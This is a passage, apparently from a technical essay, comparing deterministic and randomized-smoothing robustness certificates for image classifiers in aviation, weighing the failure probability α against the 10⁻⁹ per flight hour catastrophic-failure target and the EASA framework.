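Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for supervised and unsupervised learning. It also reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to specific parts of aviation. The framework sets objectives but lets developers choose the tools to meet them, so a developer would have to argue that a given type of certificate is adequate.

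For large airliners, a failure condition that would be catastrophic must have an average probability of no more than about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. This limit can't be compared directly with α = 10⁻³, because it applies to catastrophic failures of an aircraft system from any cause, while α bounds the chance that one run of CERTIFY issues a mathematically false statement.

Suppose a camera system certifies ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour. At α = 0.001, it could issue up to 36 false certificates an hour on average. Reducing that to below 10⁻⁹ an hour would require α of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, and keeping a radius of 3.81σ would then take 4.5 times as many samples. With Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network and graphics cards, the system would need about 680 cards instead of 150. Even 150 is far too many for an aircraft, so this design is impractical even at α = 0.001.

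Meeting that bound would not show that the system meets the aviation target, either. A false certificate causes harm only if an attacker also finds a perturbation that exploits it and no other safeguard catches the mistake. Ordinary errors are far more frequent. A classifier with LipNeXt's 92.7% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images would misclassify about 2,600 of 36,000 similar images an hour, even without an attacker. A deterministic certificate has no sampling error, but it does not prevent those mistakes. Only the design of the wider system, with independent sensors and checks, could bring the rate of catastrophic failures near the target.

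### The case for each kind of certificate

The strongest argument for insisting on deterministic certificates concerns their assumptions more than the size of α. A deterministic certificate is a claim about one fixed function, so an auditor can repeat the calculation years later and get the same answer, and the claim holds even if an attacker knows every detail of the system. A smoothing certificate needs noise that nobody could predict or influence, a limit on the number of attempts, and a record that the operator drew the samples only once. These conditions are achievable, but an organisation can get any of them wrong, and the certificate itself may not show the failure.

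The deterministic certificate also covers the answer the system gives, so an attacker cannot force an abstention inside the certified ball. For a system that must answer every time, this advantage matters more than the failure probability α.

The strongest argument for accepting high-probability certificates is that the failure probability α can be made much smaller than the other risks. With a unanimous vote, reducing α from 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹² takes four times as many samples, and at that level a hardware fault, a programming mistake or an ordinary misclassification is far more likely to cause harm. Deterministic certificates carry some of the same risks, because rounding errors can invalidate them too. Eliminating sampling error would not make a system noticeably safer while these larger risks remain.

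Insisting on determinism can also leave an operator with fewer guarantees. On ImageNet at radius 1.0, no deterministic method certifies a quarter of the images. An operator who rejects smoothing must either accept a classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 41.0% or deploy one with no certificates. An uncertified prediction offers less assurance than a certificate with a one-in-a-billion chance of error.

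The case for deterministic certification is strongest for live systems that face attackers, must always answer, and work with small images or few classes, where Lipschitz networks are already competitive. For offline evaluation, a reasonable standard is to set each certificate's failure probability α to 0.001 divided by the number of inputs, provided that someone other than the supplier controls the noise.
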